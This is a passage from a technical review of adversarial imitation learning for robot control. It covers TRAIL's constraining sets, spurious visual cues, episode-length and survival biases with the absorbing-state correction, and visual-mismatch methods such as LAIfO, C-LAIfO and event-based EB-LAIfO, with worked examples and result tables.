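A wide range of values of $\lambda$ removes the camera-angle cue and keeps the block cue, but only values between 3.65 and 3.9 would remove the layouts and keep the block at this stage. This second range widens as the agent's success rate approaches 50%, where holding the block no longer reveals the setting, and then shrinks again. Once the agent holds the block in 70% of frames, the block cue disappears when $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.2, so no value removes the layouts and keeps the block. A memorised layout looks much like skill by this measure because it is common in successful demonstrations and absent from both the failures and the agent's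 attempts.

TRAIL avoids the problem by requiring the discriminator to treat expert and agent alike only in frames where they should look alike, leaving it free to separate them elsewhere. Because the penalty applies to the discriminator's output, not its features, the network can still represent where the red cube is, which it needs to recognise a lift, as long as it doesn't use the cube's starting position to tell expert from agent.

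### What the designer has to get right

The method assumes that the constraining sets contain no information about the task. This is easy to satisfy when a robot arm starts away from an object and has to fetch it, but harder when the task begins immediately. If a robot has to keep a pole balanced or a tray level, a good controller and a bad one may already differ within the first second, and the penalty would teach the discriminator to ignore that difference. Using random behaviour for these sets avoids this problem, but as with DisentanGAIL's limit, it fails if random movements make more progress in one setting than in the other.

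In some tasks, the opening scene matters. If the person had to keep the other blocks in particular arrangements that were in place from the start, TRAIL would teach the discriminator to ignore those arrangements. The labels are still ambiguous with a constraining set, so the reward depends on the designer's judgement and will be wrong if that judgement is wrong.

Constraining sets can also miss cues that appear only later in an episode. Suppose a lamp comes on halfway through every demonstration, or a scratch under the gripper becomes visible only when the arm lifts. Opening frames contain neither cue. Random behaviour might reveal the scratch, because the arm moves around, but it would miss the lamp if someone switched it on only during demonstrations. Both kinds of set are poor at catching a person's habits, such as a smooth reach or a raised elbow, because a random policy lacks them and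 ten frames show little of them, though the agent can at least copy these habits.

Moving backgrounds would also be difficult for constraining sets. In one test, *SeMAIL* (2023) placed a simulated cheetah in front of videos, with different sets of videos for the expert and the agent. Constraining sets made from opening frames would show only the beginning of each video and could miss later scenes. SeMAIL instead trains a model that represents the task and the background separately, and gives the discriminator only the task part. Its discriminator scored behaviour at close to 0.5, while the discriminator of V-MAIL, an earlier method that kept everything in the image, gave the agent almost no positive signal.

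Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that one could devise tasks with shifting differences for which suitable sets would be difficult or impossible to construct. They argue that the sets don't have to be complete. Sets that capture only some kinds of irrelevance "will still result in improvements in performance", so TRAIL should beat GAIL whenever the designer knows anything about what is irrelevant.

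This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it isn't guaranteed. Suppose there are two spurious cues, say the gripper's colour and the lamp that comes on later, and each works like the background in the first section's example, with the agent's version appearing in all agent frames and, independently, in 1% of expert frames. In frames where both cues are visible, learning about the block adds about 0.00008 to the discriminator's objective. If the constraining sets remove the colour but not the lamp, this rises to about 0.008. Without either cue, it would be 0.385. Removing one cue makes the block a hundred times more useful to the discriminator, but that is still only 2% of its value without either cue, so the reward might barely improve. Partial sets should help most when the cues they miss are weak, rare or within the agent's control. None of the experiments tested this by deliberately leaving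 a strong cue out of the constraining sets.

With TRAIL, the designer doesn't have to list potential spurious associations, but does have to choose frames in which nothing relevant happens, and that choice depends on knowing how the task begins. The paper's conclusion that TRAIL requires no knowledge of these associations therefore needs qualifying.

### Later uses and alternatives

The most direct reuse came from an overlapping team, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020). *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* learned a reward from stored recordings, without any new practice by the agent. The team had 8,000 simulated episodes per task, about a quarter of them successful, and used a random selection of the successes as demonstrations. The rest were unlabelled, so more than a fifth of the data used as non-expert examples for the reward model was actually successful.

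They compared constraining sets, again made from the first ten frames, with Xu and Denil's correction for mislabelled successes. Each figure is an average over three runs, and an episode lasts 400 steps.

| Reward model | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation and a split of the data | 173 | 232 |
| The same, with constraining sets | 224 | 178 |
| The same, with the mislabelling correction | 214 | 257 |
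| True reward | 312 | 300 |

Constraining sets helped by about 50 points on one of these tasks and hurt by about 50 on the other. The variation between runs was as high as 25 points, so neither difference looks like pure noise, although three runs are too few to be sure. The mislabelling correction did best overall, and the team made it the default.

The source of the data may explain why the sets were less useful here. The demonstrations were drawn at random from the same pool as the unlabelled episodes, with the same robot and camera, so no systematic cue separated the two. The sets could only reduce memorisation, and a bigger problem for the reward model was that some successes were labelled as failures. This explanation fits the original experiments, where TRAIL's advantage was largest when the expert and agent looked different or the table was cluttered.

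The offline version applies the penalty only if the expert's opening frames have a higher average score than the unlabelled ones, instead of checking the discriminator's accuracy. If every opening frame scores 0.1, the discriminator is wrong about all the expert's frames and right about all the others, so its accuracy is exactly one half. The original condition then keeps the penalty on, although the scores no longer separate the two sets. The newer condition switches it off because the averages are equal. The team found that the two conditions worked similarly well.

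Ovinnikov and Buhmann cite TRAIL as a remedy for overfitting to irrelevant visual features and propose a penalty that doesn't require the designer to pick out uninformative frames by hand. It favours features whose relation to the expert label stays the same across different sources of data, such as several experts or several stages of the agent's training. This works only if the data vary in the right way. If the gripper is dark in every expert recording and light in every agent frame, the relation between its colour and the label never changes, so the penalty would not reject that cue. A pair of opening frames is enough to expose it. Their experiments used a simple navigation task and simulated walking robots, so they don't show how the penalty would handle the images for which Żołna and colleagues designed TRAIL.

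## Episode length, endings and speed as cues

Constraining sets made from opening frames give the discriminator no information about the rest of an episode. A person stops recording after lifting the block, while an agent with a fixed episode length goes on holding it. A person may also hesitate before a difficult grasp where the agent doesn't. These differences give the discriminator a cue even when either the person or the agent could have produced each image, because a frame's score depends on how often each of them produces it.

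### How single frames carry timing

Suppose each demonstration lasts 100 steps, with 90 to reach and lift the block and 10 to hold it up. The agent copies the movement perfectly, but its episodes last 200 steps, so it holds the block for 110. Holding then makes up 10% of expert frames and 55% of agent frames, and the ideal discriminator gives a holding frame a score of only 0.15.

| Length of agent's episode | Holding frames in agent data | Reward $-\log(1-D)$ while reaching and lifting | Reward while holding |
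|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 55% | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 100 steps | 10% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 92 steps | 2% | 0.65 | 1.72 |

With 200-step episodes, the agent earns over six times as much reward per step for lifting the block as for holding it, so it can increase its reward by putting the block down and lifting it again. It could also match the human expert's proportions of lifting and holding by lifting the block at half the expert's speed, over 180 steps.

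Pauses work the same way. If a person spends 30% of the time hovering above the block and the agent 10%, hovering earns a reward of 1.39 per step and everything else 0.58. People who steer a robot remotely do slow down most at such moments. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026), researchers trained a model to replay remotely steered arm movements at the pace of people using a handheld gripper. The model sped the arm up by a factor of 1.57 next to grasps and releases, and by 1.28 in between. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) also links pauses in expert data to moments that need precision.

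A discriminator that receives pairs of frames, like the one used by Stadie and colleagues, can detect speed directly. Using single frames hides the speed of each movement, but the proportion of frames at each stage of the task still carries information about timing. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) found a similar sensitivity to timing in policies that store past frames. Their simulated robot had to pick up a cube a set number of times and then press a button. Two 5-second pauses cut its successes from 47 to 16 out of 50, mostly because it pressed the button too early. A policy trained without time stamps still succeeded only 21 times with the pauses, because its memory sampled the episode at regular intervals and paused frames took up some of the places.

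### Actor early stopping

The last row of the table shows the effect of actor early stopping, which Żołna and colleagues used in TRAIL and in their strongest GAIL baseline. Successful frames in the agent's data push the discriminator towards irrelevant cues (see the first section). Actor early stopping restarts the episode soon after success, which keeps these frames rare, so a lifted block remains a good sign that a frame came from the expert.

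Their adaptive rule restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has exceeded the median score of the episode so far for 10 consecutive steps. Suppose scores stay around 0.2 while the arm approaches a cube and jump to 0.6 when the arm grips it. The median remains near 0.2, so the episode restarts ten steps after the grip, which is half a second for the Jaco arm.

The rule compares scores only within an episode, so it can still work when a cue lowers every score. In the first section's example with a mismatched background, a held block still scored about 15 times as high as an empty gripper. But the rule depends on the discriminator responding to progress. If the discriminator scores frames by a memorised layout, the score hardly changes during an episode and gives no useful signal for stopping. This may partly explain why early stopping alone did so badly with the extra blocks. Taken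 literally, the rule would also restart an episode after about ten steps if the score rose steadily from the start. The agents learned anyway, so real scores probably fluctuate enough to prevent this in most episodes.

Żołna and colleagues compared three stopping rules on Jaco tasks: lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on another cube.

| Stopping rule | Result |
|---|---|
| After 50 steps (2.5 seconds) | Can be very effective when tuned, but no single setting suits every task |
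| Adaptive, from discriminator scores | Human-level performance on all three tasks |
| Adaptive, from the true reward | Clearly the best |

Ending episodes based on the true reward shows how much a perfect stopping rule could help, but it needs the reward that imitation is supposed to replace. When episodes ended at a fixed step, performance on the stacking task was very sensitive to the step chosen. An episode that is too short probably ends before the agent can practise placing the cube, and one that is too long fills the data with finished stacks. Finding the right length takes repeated training runs and some measure of success to compare them.

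Xu and Denil change the loss instead of the data. Their correction requires estimating the fraction of agent frames that show success, which changes as the agent learns. Early stopping keeps that fraction low, so the ordinary "agent" label stays nearly correct.

### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

When the agent's actions can end an episode, the reward formula can distort its behaviour even if the discriminator relies on no cue. Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every frame. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is then 0.69 at every step, so the agent gets a total of 13.9 for finishing a task in 20 steps and 138.6 for wandering about for 200. This incentive to prolong episodes is called survival bias. The reward $\log D$ is −0.69 at every step, so finishing in 20 steps gives −13.9, while ending the episode in three steps gives −2.1, even if the agent does so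 by falling over. This incentive to end episodes early is called termination bias.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the always-positive reward on a simulated one-legged hopper, in a task where the episode ends when the hopper falls. With the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5 and no demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behaviour cloning. A respectable score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a discriminator has learned anything.

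Training the discriminator doesn't remove the bias. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a task that has two ordinary states, A and B, and a goal. The expert goes from A to B to the goal, while the agent goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. Moving from A to B makes up half of each dataset, so $D=1/2$ and the reward is 0.69. Moving from B to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so $D=2/3$ and the reward is 1.10. The expert never moves from B to A, so the reward for that step is 0. With a discount of 0.99, the expert's path has a return of $0.69+0.99\times1.10=1.78$ and the agent's detour has a return of 2.44. If the agent moved between A and B forever, its return would be 34.8.

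Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, show that even a perfect discriminator has this problem if it gives a fixed positive reward for expert actions and zero for all others. Just before the goal, the agent can alternate between expert and non-expert actions forever. This yields more than finishing for any discount factor above 0.618, and about 50 times the reward for the final step at 0.99.

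### The absorbing-state correction

The bias arises because most software assumes that an agent earns nothing after an episode ends. Zero is a bad outcome when every step pays and a good one when every step costs. Kostrikov and colleagues replace this assumption with a learned value. They add an absorbing state, which leads only to itself, to the end of every finished episode, both the expert's and the agent's. One extra number in the observation is 1 in this state and 0 everywhere else, and all the other numbers are 0 in it. The discriminator learns a reward $r_{\text{abs}}$ for the absorbing state as it does for any other. If the last real step earns $r_{\text{last}}$, the return from that step onwards becomes

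$$r_{\text{last}}+\gamma\, r_{\text{abs}}+\gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}}+\dots=r_{\text{last}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,r_{\text{abs}}.$$

In the example, with one absorbing frame per episode, these frames make up a third of the expert's data and a fifth of the agent's, so each has a reward of 0.98. The reward becomes 0.61 for moving from A to B and 0.98 for reaching the goal.

| Path | Return if nothing follows the ending | Return with the absorbing state |
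|---|---|---|
| A, B, goal | 1.78 | 97.7 |
| One detour, then goal | 2.44 | 96.4 |
| Looping for ever | 34.8 | 30.5 |

The expert's path is now the best because it reaches the absorbing state soonest. Kostrikov and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated arm that had to reach or push blocks, using demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward and no correction, the agent failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly.

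Computing the infinite sum directly from the formula was much less stable for them than letting the critic learn it step by step. *RAPID* (2025), a method for flying drones quickly from camera images, computes the value directly because learning it step by step often caused instability. It follows *LS-IQ* (2023) in setting the absorbing state's reward to a fixed maximum for the expert and a fixed minimum for the agent. These fixed rewards may explain why the direct calculation worked better there.

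The correction has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways. In the table, nearly all of the expert's return comes from the absorbing state, so an agent that ended its episode in the wrong way could earn almost as much. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, with three training runs per method.

| Reward | Reach the goal | Unlock a door, reach the goal | Open the red door, not the other three | Open the red door, then the blue one | Reach the goal, avoid lava |
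|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\log D$ | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| $\log D$, with $D$ fixed at 0.5 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Absorbing-state correction | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

In the last three tasks, a mistake can also end the episode. The correction did worse there than the log-ratio, although Jena and colleagues used their own version of the correction, with a different learning algorithm from the original. They call the log-ratio neutral because it can be positive or negative, but it stops being neutral when the discriminator confidently rejects the agent's frames. With a mismatched background, as in the first section's example, even holding the block earns a negative reward, so the agent gains by ending the episode. The grid worlds had no such mismatch.

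The imitation library, which implements GAIL and related methods, raises an error by default if a user trains GAIL on episodes of varying length. According to its documentation, people design the rules for ending an episode by hand, so endings reveal information about the true reward. In two standard tasks, an agent can succeed by learning only whether the reward should be positive or negative. The absorbing-state correction lets every algorithm use that information equally but doesn't remove it, so the developers recommend episodes of fixed length.

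### Telling a timing cue from a biased formula

A slow agent may be copying a slow demonstrator, or it may be prolonging the episode to collect more positive reward. Retraining with the discriminator's output fixed at 0.5 helps separate these explanations. The discriminator can no longer respond to any cue, so any remaining preference for long or short episodes comes from the reward formula and how episode endings are handled. *DERAIL* (2020) has a smaller test with three states, in which the agent can either move between two of them until time runs out or leave early. The reward per step is +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm with survival bias does well on the first version and badly on the second.

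The remedies can conflict. Fixed-length episodes remove the formula's bias because the agent can't change how many rewards it collects. But they produced the holding cue in this section's first table, where the person stopped after 100 steps and the agent could not stop. Removing that cue means changing the data, for example by asking the person to keep holding the block until step 200 or by restarting the agent earlier. An absorbing state can't help if only the person can end an episode, because the agent can never reach it.

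Early stopping introduces its own bias if the software treats a restart as a true ending. Under an always-positive reward, the agent would then lose its future rewards each time it succeeded. *Handling Time Limits*, part of the manual for the standard reinforcement learning toolkit Gymnasium, calls an ending imposed from outside the task a truncation. After a truncation, the critic should still count the value of the situation that would have followed. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), researchers ended episodes whenever an expert stopped the robot. When they treated these stops as true endings, the policy learned to avoid them above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the reward for interventions was always zero. Treating the stops as truncations prevented this. Żołna and colleagues' learning rule has no special case for the last step, so their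 restarts count as truncations.

### Human and machine-made demonstrations

Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks to compare design choices. Their discriminators received numerical measurements, so visual cues played no part. In five of the tasks, longer episodes went with better behaviour. On these tasks, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ did much better than the others without the absorbing-state correction, but the correction removed this advantage, so much of the reward's apparent success at imitation had come from survival bias.

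Two of the tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a five-fingered hand, had demonstrations from both people and a trained program.

| Choice | Best with the program's demonstrations | Best with human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | $-\log(1-D)$ |
| Discriminator's input | States and actions | States only |
| Regularisation | Spectral normalisation among the best | Xu and Denil's correction |

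Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators and lower learning rates, which suggests that a person's habits are easier to overfit than a program's. People sometimes paused to think and decided for themselves when the task was done. The agent always had 200 steps, but some demonstrations were longer. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this forced the agent to make similar movements at a different speed, which would explain why giving the discriminator the actions hurt performance.

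They also offer an explanation for the difference in rewards. With an ideal discriminator, the log-ratio reward penalises the agent without limit for visiting a state that the expert never visits, while the penalty under $-\log(1-D)$ is bounded. An agent that can't stop when the person did may be unable to avoid such states. The evidence comes from only two tasks, and some of the human hammering demonstrations probably failed, so timing may not account for the whole difference.

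Both timing problems remain in recent work that uses no discriminator. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, derive a reward from a behaviour-cloning policy and use it to improve a large pretrained robot model. Their reward is positive for the expert's actions, so they shift it below zero to make the robot finish. Success ends the episode in their tasks, so pressure to finish favours success, and the success rate on a threading task rose from 14% to 92%. The shift does not correct for a demonstrator's hesitation, which they warn the method will reinforce.

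## Changes of lighting and background

When the lighting or background changes, every frame may look different even if the agent behaves exactly as the expert did. A pause, by contrast, can let the discriminator identify the expert even when the scenes look identical. The darkened gripper in the TRAIL experiments was a small change in appearance. Later methods address changes in the light level or in the colours of much of the scene.

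### The same states in different pictures

Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, define visual mismatch formally. The expert and the agent have the same states, actions, dynamics, starting conditions and true reward. They differ only in the observation function $U$, which gives the probability of each image $x$ in a given state $s$:

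$$x^E_t\sim U_E(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad x^A_t\sim U_A(\cdot\mid s_t).$$

Each image has two parts, $x=(\bar x,\hat x)$. The part $\bar x$ shows progress on the task and transfers between the settings, while $\hat x$ contains distractors such as brightness or wall colour. The aim is to find an encoder whose output depends only on $\bar x$.

This excludes an expert with a longer arm or a different body. It may exclude even identical robots because, as Burnwal and colleagues point out, a mechanical fault, a low battery or a change in surface friction alters a robot's dynamics. A moved camera fits the definition, since it changes only the observation function. But it makes the split into two parts awkward, because some cues, like the tilt of Stadie and colleagues' pendulum, then belong to both.

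### Two methods built for matching settings

*Visual Imitation Learning with Patch Rewards* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2023) introduced PatchAIL, whose discriminator works directly on pixels and scores many overlapping patches of the image separately. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks such as making a two-legged walker run, it produces a 39 × 39 grid of scores, each from a square patch 22 pixels wide. The algorithm combines the scores into one reward and adjusts it by how closely the pattern of scores resembles the pattern for expert images. Liu and colleagues argue that a single score for the whole image can depend on too few regions. However, patches offer no obvious protection against a changed background, because the discriminator can then recognize expert images from any patch that shows the background.

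*Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information* (Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis, 2023) introduced LAIfO, which compares the agent with the expert in a latent space instead of in pixels. An encoder turns the last few frames into a short vector $z$. The policy and the critic take $z$ as input, and the discriminator scores pairs of successive vectors, $(z,z')$. Only gradients from the critic's error update the encoder. On 13 tasks with 100 expert episodes each, LAIfO scored higher than PatchAIL on nine and lower on four. On the eleven tasks where computing time could be compared, LAIfO reached three quarters of the expert's score in 15% to 90% of the time PatchAIL took. With a single demonstration of a running walker, LAIfO scored 612 and PatchAIL 494, against the expert's 640.

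Both methods assume that the expert and the agent act in the same environment. The analysis behind LAIfO shows what happens otherwise. If the true reward depends on states and not on actions, and $z$ keeps everything that the images reveal about the state, then

$$|J_E-J_A|\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}\bigl(\rho_E(z,z'),\rho_A(z,z')\bigr).$$

Here $J_E$ and $J_A$ are the expert's and the agent's total discounted rewards, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\gamma$ is the discount and $\rho$ gives the frequency of each pair. The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ is 0 when the frequencies are identical and 1 when the expert and the agent have no pair in common. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the right-hand side is 200 times the distance. The total rewards of two policies can differ by at most 100, so the bound is useful only when the distance is below one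 half. If $z$ reveals the light level, the expert and the agent never share a pair, so the distance is 1 and the bound is useless even if the agent behaves exactly like the expert. The 2024 paper proves that the same bound holds across two settings if $z$ depends only on $\bar x$.

### C-LAIfO: training the encoder to ignore brightness

C-LAIfO extends LAIfO with a contrastive loss, which pulls matching examples together in the latent space and pushes others apart. As the agent acts, the algorithm stores the agent's images and repeats four updates.

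1. **Contrastive update.** The algorithm draws 256 stacks of three frames from the agent's experience and makes two randomly altered copies of each, for example a brighter one and a darker one. The encoder turns the 512 copies into vectors, and the loss rewards it for giving the two copies of each stack similar vectors.
2. **Discriminator update.** The encoder, held fixed, turns unaltered frames from the expert and the agent into vectors. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's pairs of successive vectors from the agent's.
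3. **Critic update.** The algorithm computes the reward $-\log(1-D)$ from unaltered frames, and the critic learns to predict future reward from altered ones. The critic's error also changes the encoder.
4. **Policy update.** The policy learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly, again from altered frames.

For a copy $i$ whose partner is $j$, the contrastive loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(i,j)/\eta}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(i,k)/\eta}},$$

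where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, between −1 and 1, and $\eta$ is a constant that C-LAIfO sets to 1. Suppose a tiny batch contains a standing walker and a fallen one, each in a bright and a dark copy. If the encoder sorts images by brightness, the bright standing walker might have a similarity of 0.9 with the bright fallen one and 0.2 with the other two, which gives a loss of 1.39. If the encoder sorts by pose, the 0.9 belongs to the dark standing walker instead, and the loss falls to 0.69. Training therefore favours pose over brightness.

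The discriminator, critic and policy all use these vectors, whereas DisentanGAIL and the method of Stadie and colleagues use protected features only for the reward. The encoder trains only on the agent's images, so it has to learn to tolerate the expert's lighting from the random alterations. These therefore need to cover the actual difference between the settings.

Giammarino and colleagues tested C-LAIfO under a change of lighting alone, using random brightness as the augmentation, and under a fuller change of appearance, using random colour changes. LAIfO and PatchAIL received the same augmentations. Scores are averages over six runs, reported with standard deviations.

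| Method | Lighting | Full mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| C-LAIfO | 895 ± 37 | 509 ± 235 |
| LAIfO with augmentation | 64.6 ± 63 | 206 ± 210 |
| DisentanGAIL | 28.1 ± 9 | 30.6 ± 13 |
| PatchAIL with augmentation | 18.4 ± 6 | 122 ± 67 |

The lighting result is clear, but in the full test the runs vary so much that some LAIfO runs may well have beaten some C-LAIfO runs. The fall from 895 to 509 is to be expected from the augmentation. Randomly changing the brightness of the whole image imitates a new light level, but recolouring the whole image does not imitate a new floor next to an unchanged body. Żołna and colleagues' augmentations failed to hide a dark gripper for the same reason.

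When the researchers stopped the critic's error from updating the encoder, the agent failed even on the easiest lighting difference. The contrastive loss alone keeps whatever helps to distinguish one stack of frames from another, which need not be what determines the reward. When they replaced the contrastive loss with BYOL, which pulls matching copies together without pushing others apart, the agent did worse on the hardest lighting difference.

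The third change was to the augmentation. C-LAIfO did poorly with no augmentation and with a generic set of brightness, colour and geometric changes. The flips in the generic set may explain its poor result. An upside-down picture of a standing walker looks much like a walker on its head, so the contrastive loss trains the encoder to represent the two poses similarly. The designer therefore has to know roughly how the settings differ, which the researchers call a main limitation of C-LAIfO. TRAIL instead requires knowing which frames contain no progress on the task.

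They also checked whether the features group images by pose. In plots of the two main directions of variation, C-LAIfO was the only method that placed expert behaviour from the two settings together. The grouping also held for an appearance not used in training, although this tested only the encoder, not a policy.

#### A simulated hand

The Adroit tasks use a simulated five-fingered hand to open a door, hammer a nail or reposition a pen. The agent received a sparse true reward plus the discriminator's reward. Its policy also used the hand's own sensor readings. The expert videos differed from the agent's images in lighting or colour. The table gives averages over ten runs of 4 million steps.

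| Task and difference | LAIfO | C-LAIfO |
|---|---|---|
| Door, lighting | 106 ± 75 | 165 ± 6 |
| Door, colour | 96 ± 80 | 160 ± 12 |
| Hammer, lighting | 181 ± 4 | 183 ± 1 |
| Hammer, colour | 103 ± 86 | 178 ± 11 |
| Pen, lighting | 59 ± 12 | 64 ± 6 |
| Pen, colour | 59 ± 5 | 62 ± 7 |

C-LAIfO helped greatly on the door task and the recoloured hammer task, and hardly at all elsewhere. LAIfO's large deviations suggest that some of its runs learned the task and others did not. This is a weaker test of the discriminator than the earlier ones because the agent also receives the true reward. An agent that happens to succeed can learn from that reward even if the discriminator's reward is useless.

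### Images made only of changes

Ramazzina, Giammarino and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, remove the need to choose augmentations by changing the images before any network receives them. They took the idea from event cameras, whose pixels report changes in brightness instead of brightness itself. Their software imitates this with ordinary video. If $I_t$ is a pixel's brightness at time $t$ and $C$ is a threshold, the new pixel value is

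$$\bar x_t=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } \log I_t-\log I_{t-1}\ge C\\ -1 & \text{if } \log I_t-\log I_{t-1}\le -C\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a fixed camera, comparing each pixel with the same pixel in the previous frame would make still objects vanish. The software therefore compares each pixel with its diagonal neighbour in the previous frame, as if the camera had moved by one pixel, so the edges of still objects remain visible. LAIfO trained on the resulting images is called EB-LAIfO.

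The logarithm makes the images insensitive to overall brightness. Suppose new lighting turns every brightness $I$ into $\alpha I+\beta$, where $\alpha$ scales the light and $\beta$ adds a constant glow. The change in log brightness becomes

$$\log\frac{\alpha I_t+\beta}{\alpha I_{t-1}+\beta}\;\approx\;\log\frac{\alpha I_t}{\alpha I_{t-1}}=\log I_t-\log I_{t-1}.$$

When $\beta$ is zero, $\alpha$ cancels and the result is exact. Otherwise the approximation requires $\alpha I$ to be much larger than $\beta$ in both frames, and dark parts of the picture violate this condition first. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example:

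| Pixel's change in brightness | Original change in log brightness | Light halved | Glow of 0.1 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

With a threshold of 0.2, both pixels register a change under the original light and under the halved light, but only the brighter pixel does after the glow is added.

The derivation covers lighting changes that affect the whole scene, but not colour changes to parts of it. If a body of brightness 0.6 moves in front of a floor of brightness 0.3, the log brightness rises by 0.69 and the pixel becomes +1. If the body's brightness is 0.15, the log brightness falls by 0.69 and the pixel becomes −1. The outline remains, with its sign reversed, but it disappears if the body and the floor are about equally bright. The one-pixel shift also keeps the edges of a stationary background, so a heavily patterned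 wall would remain visible.

Ramazzina and colleagues nevertheless got their largest gains with changed colours. The scores below are averages over five runs of 500,000 steps on simulated bodies.

| What differs | EB-LAIfO | C-LAIfO |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 858 ± 108 | 441 ± 328 |
| Floor | 603 ± 271 | 123 ± 55 |
| Full mismatch | 898 ± 48 | 203 ± 78 |

Outlines may be enough for these bodies because their task is largely to move in a certain way. The gap may also reflect learning speed, since C-LAIfO trained for four times as long when it scored 509 in its own full-mismatch test. A contrastive loss takes time to train the encoder, whereas the event formula works from the first frame.

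Results on the simulated hand were mixed. Over four runs of a million steps, EB-LAIfO scored 174 and 177 on the hammer tasks with changed lighting and colour, close to the expert's 184, while C-LAIfO scored 99 and 118. C-LAIfO did better on the door with changed lighting, scoring 150 to EB-LAIfO's 111. On the recoloured door, EB-LAIfO scored 106 ± 48 and C-LAIfO scored 79 ± 81. With four runs each, these scores don't establish the researchers' claim that EB-LAIfO was significantly better.

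Adding random noise to the change in log brightness did little harm up to a standard deviation of 0.2, which is encouraging for real event cameras. The researchers acknowledge that the method is unsuitable when the task depends on appearance. TRAIL's lifting task with distractors is an example, because an event image shows the outlines of three blocks but not which one is red.

### Should the discriminator train on altered images?

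Żołna and colleagues found that the discriminator overfitted without data augmentation, and their scores on the cluttered lifting task collapsed. Giammarino and colleagues found that augmentation helped C-LAIfO when they used it to train the encoder and the critic, but made training unstable when they applied it to the discriminator's inputs. Both groups used 100 demonstrations and images of 64 × 64 pixels, so neither the number of demonstrations nor the image size explains the disagreement.

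A more likely explanation is that augmentation had much more overfitting to prevent in TRAIL than in C-LAIfO. TRAIL's discriminator had its own image network, which could memorise the block layouts in the demonstrations. C-LAIfO's discriminator receives short vectors from an encoder that it cannot change, and the main tests involve bodies moving through scenes without loose objects.

Random changes to the images may also have done more damage in C-LAIfO than in TRAIL. TRAIL's discriminator scores single frames, and a random change of brightness doesn't move the cube within a frame. C-LAIfO's discriminator compares successive vectors, and if the software alters their images separately, it adds a jump in brightness that never occurred. Until the encoder has learned to ignore brightness, this jump looks like movement. The discriminator would also learn from altered frames but score unaltered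 ones.

Other experiments suggest that the encoder matters. The original LAIfO computes the discriminator's features from augmented frames and still works well in matching settings. Liu and colleagues tried several augmentations, none of which changed colour, on only one task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. When the discriminator shared the critic's encoder, the strongest augmentation seemed to make learning faster but less stable. When the discriminator had its own encoder, none of the augmentations led to success. Nobody has run C-LAIfO's discriminator on TRAIL's cluttered table, which would show whether a fixed encoder is enough to prevent memorisation there.

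### When the background moves

The event method discards what stays still and smooth, so it handles moving backgrounds poorly. A video playing behind the robot changes the brightness of many pixels, and the formula treats these changes like those the robot causes. Suppose the robot fills a tenth of a 64 × 64 image, and half of its pixels and a fifth of the background's cross the threshold. The robot produces about 205 events and the video about 737, so 78% of the events are irrelevant. If the videos behind the expert differ from those behind the agent, the discriminator can still use them to tell the two apart. The published tests don't measure this, because they changed light and colour but not the motion of the scene. Random brightness and colour changes, as in C-LAIfO, don't alter the motion in a video.

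A network can ignore a moving object only if it has some signal that the object is irrelevant. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested whether motion alone provides that signal. They studied latent action learning, which tries to infer actions from videos that don't record them. One network compresses the change between two frames into a vector, the latent action, and another uses that vector to predict the later frame. When the background is still, the agent's action is usually the most compact description of the change. If a video plays behind the agent, the agent's body changes colour, and the camera shakes, then the description that best predicts the later frame is mostly about these distractors.

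An established method of this type did worse under these conditions than cloning the few available recorded actions. Restricting the latent action to fewer possible values didn't help, and the researchers suggest that it may encourage the network to encode the background, because the background explains more of the change. This resembles Żołna and colleagues' objection that a general restriction can leave a discriminator with only the spurious feature.

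Nikulin and colleagues raised performance by a factor of 4.2 on average by supplying true action labels for about 2.5% of the data during latent action learning. The resulting policies recovered 44% of the performance of behaviour cloning with every action labelled. A network trained only to predict the true action from two frames ignored the background videos and body colours entirely. But with so few labels, it generalised less well to new videos than the method that combined labels with latent action learning, whose features still contained much of the background. Features that ignore the distractors seen in training are therefore not necessarily robust to others.

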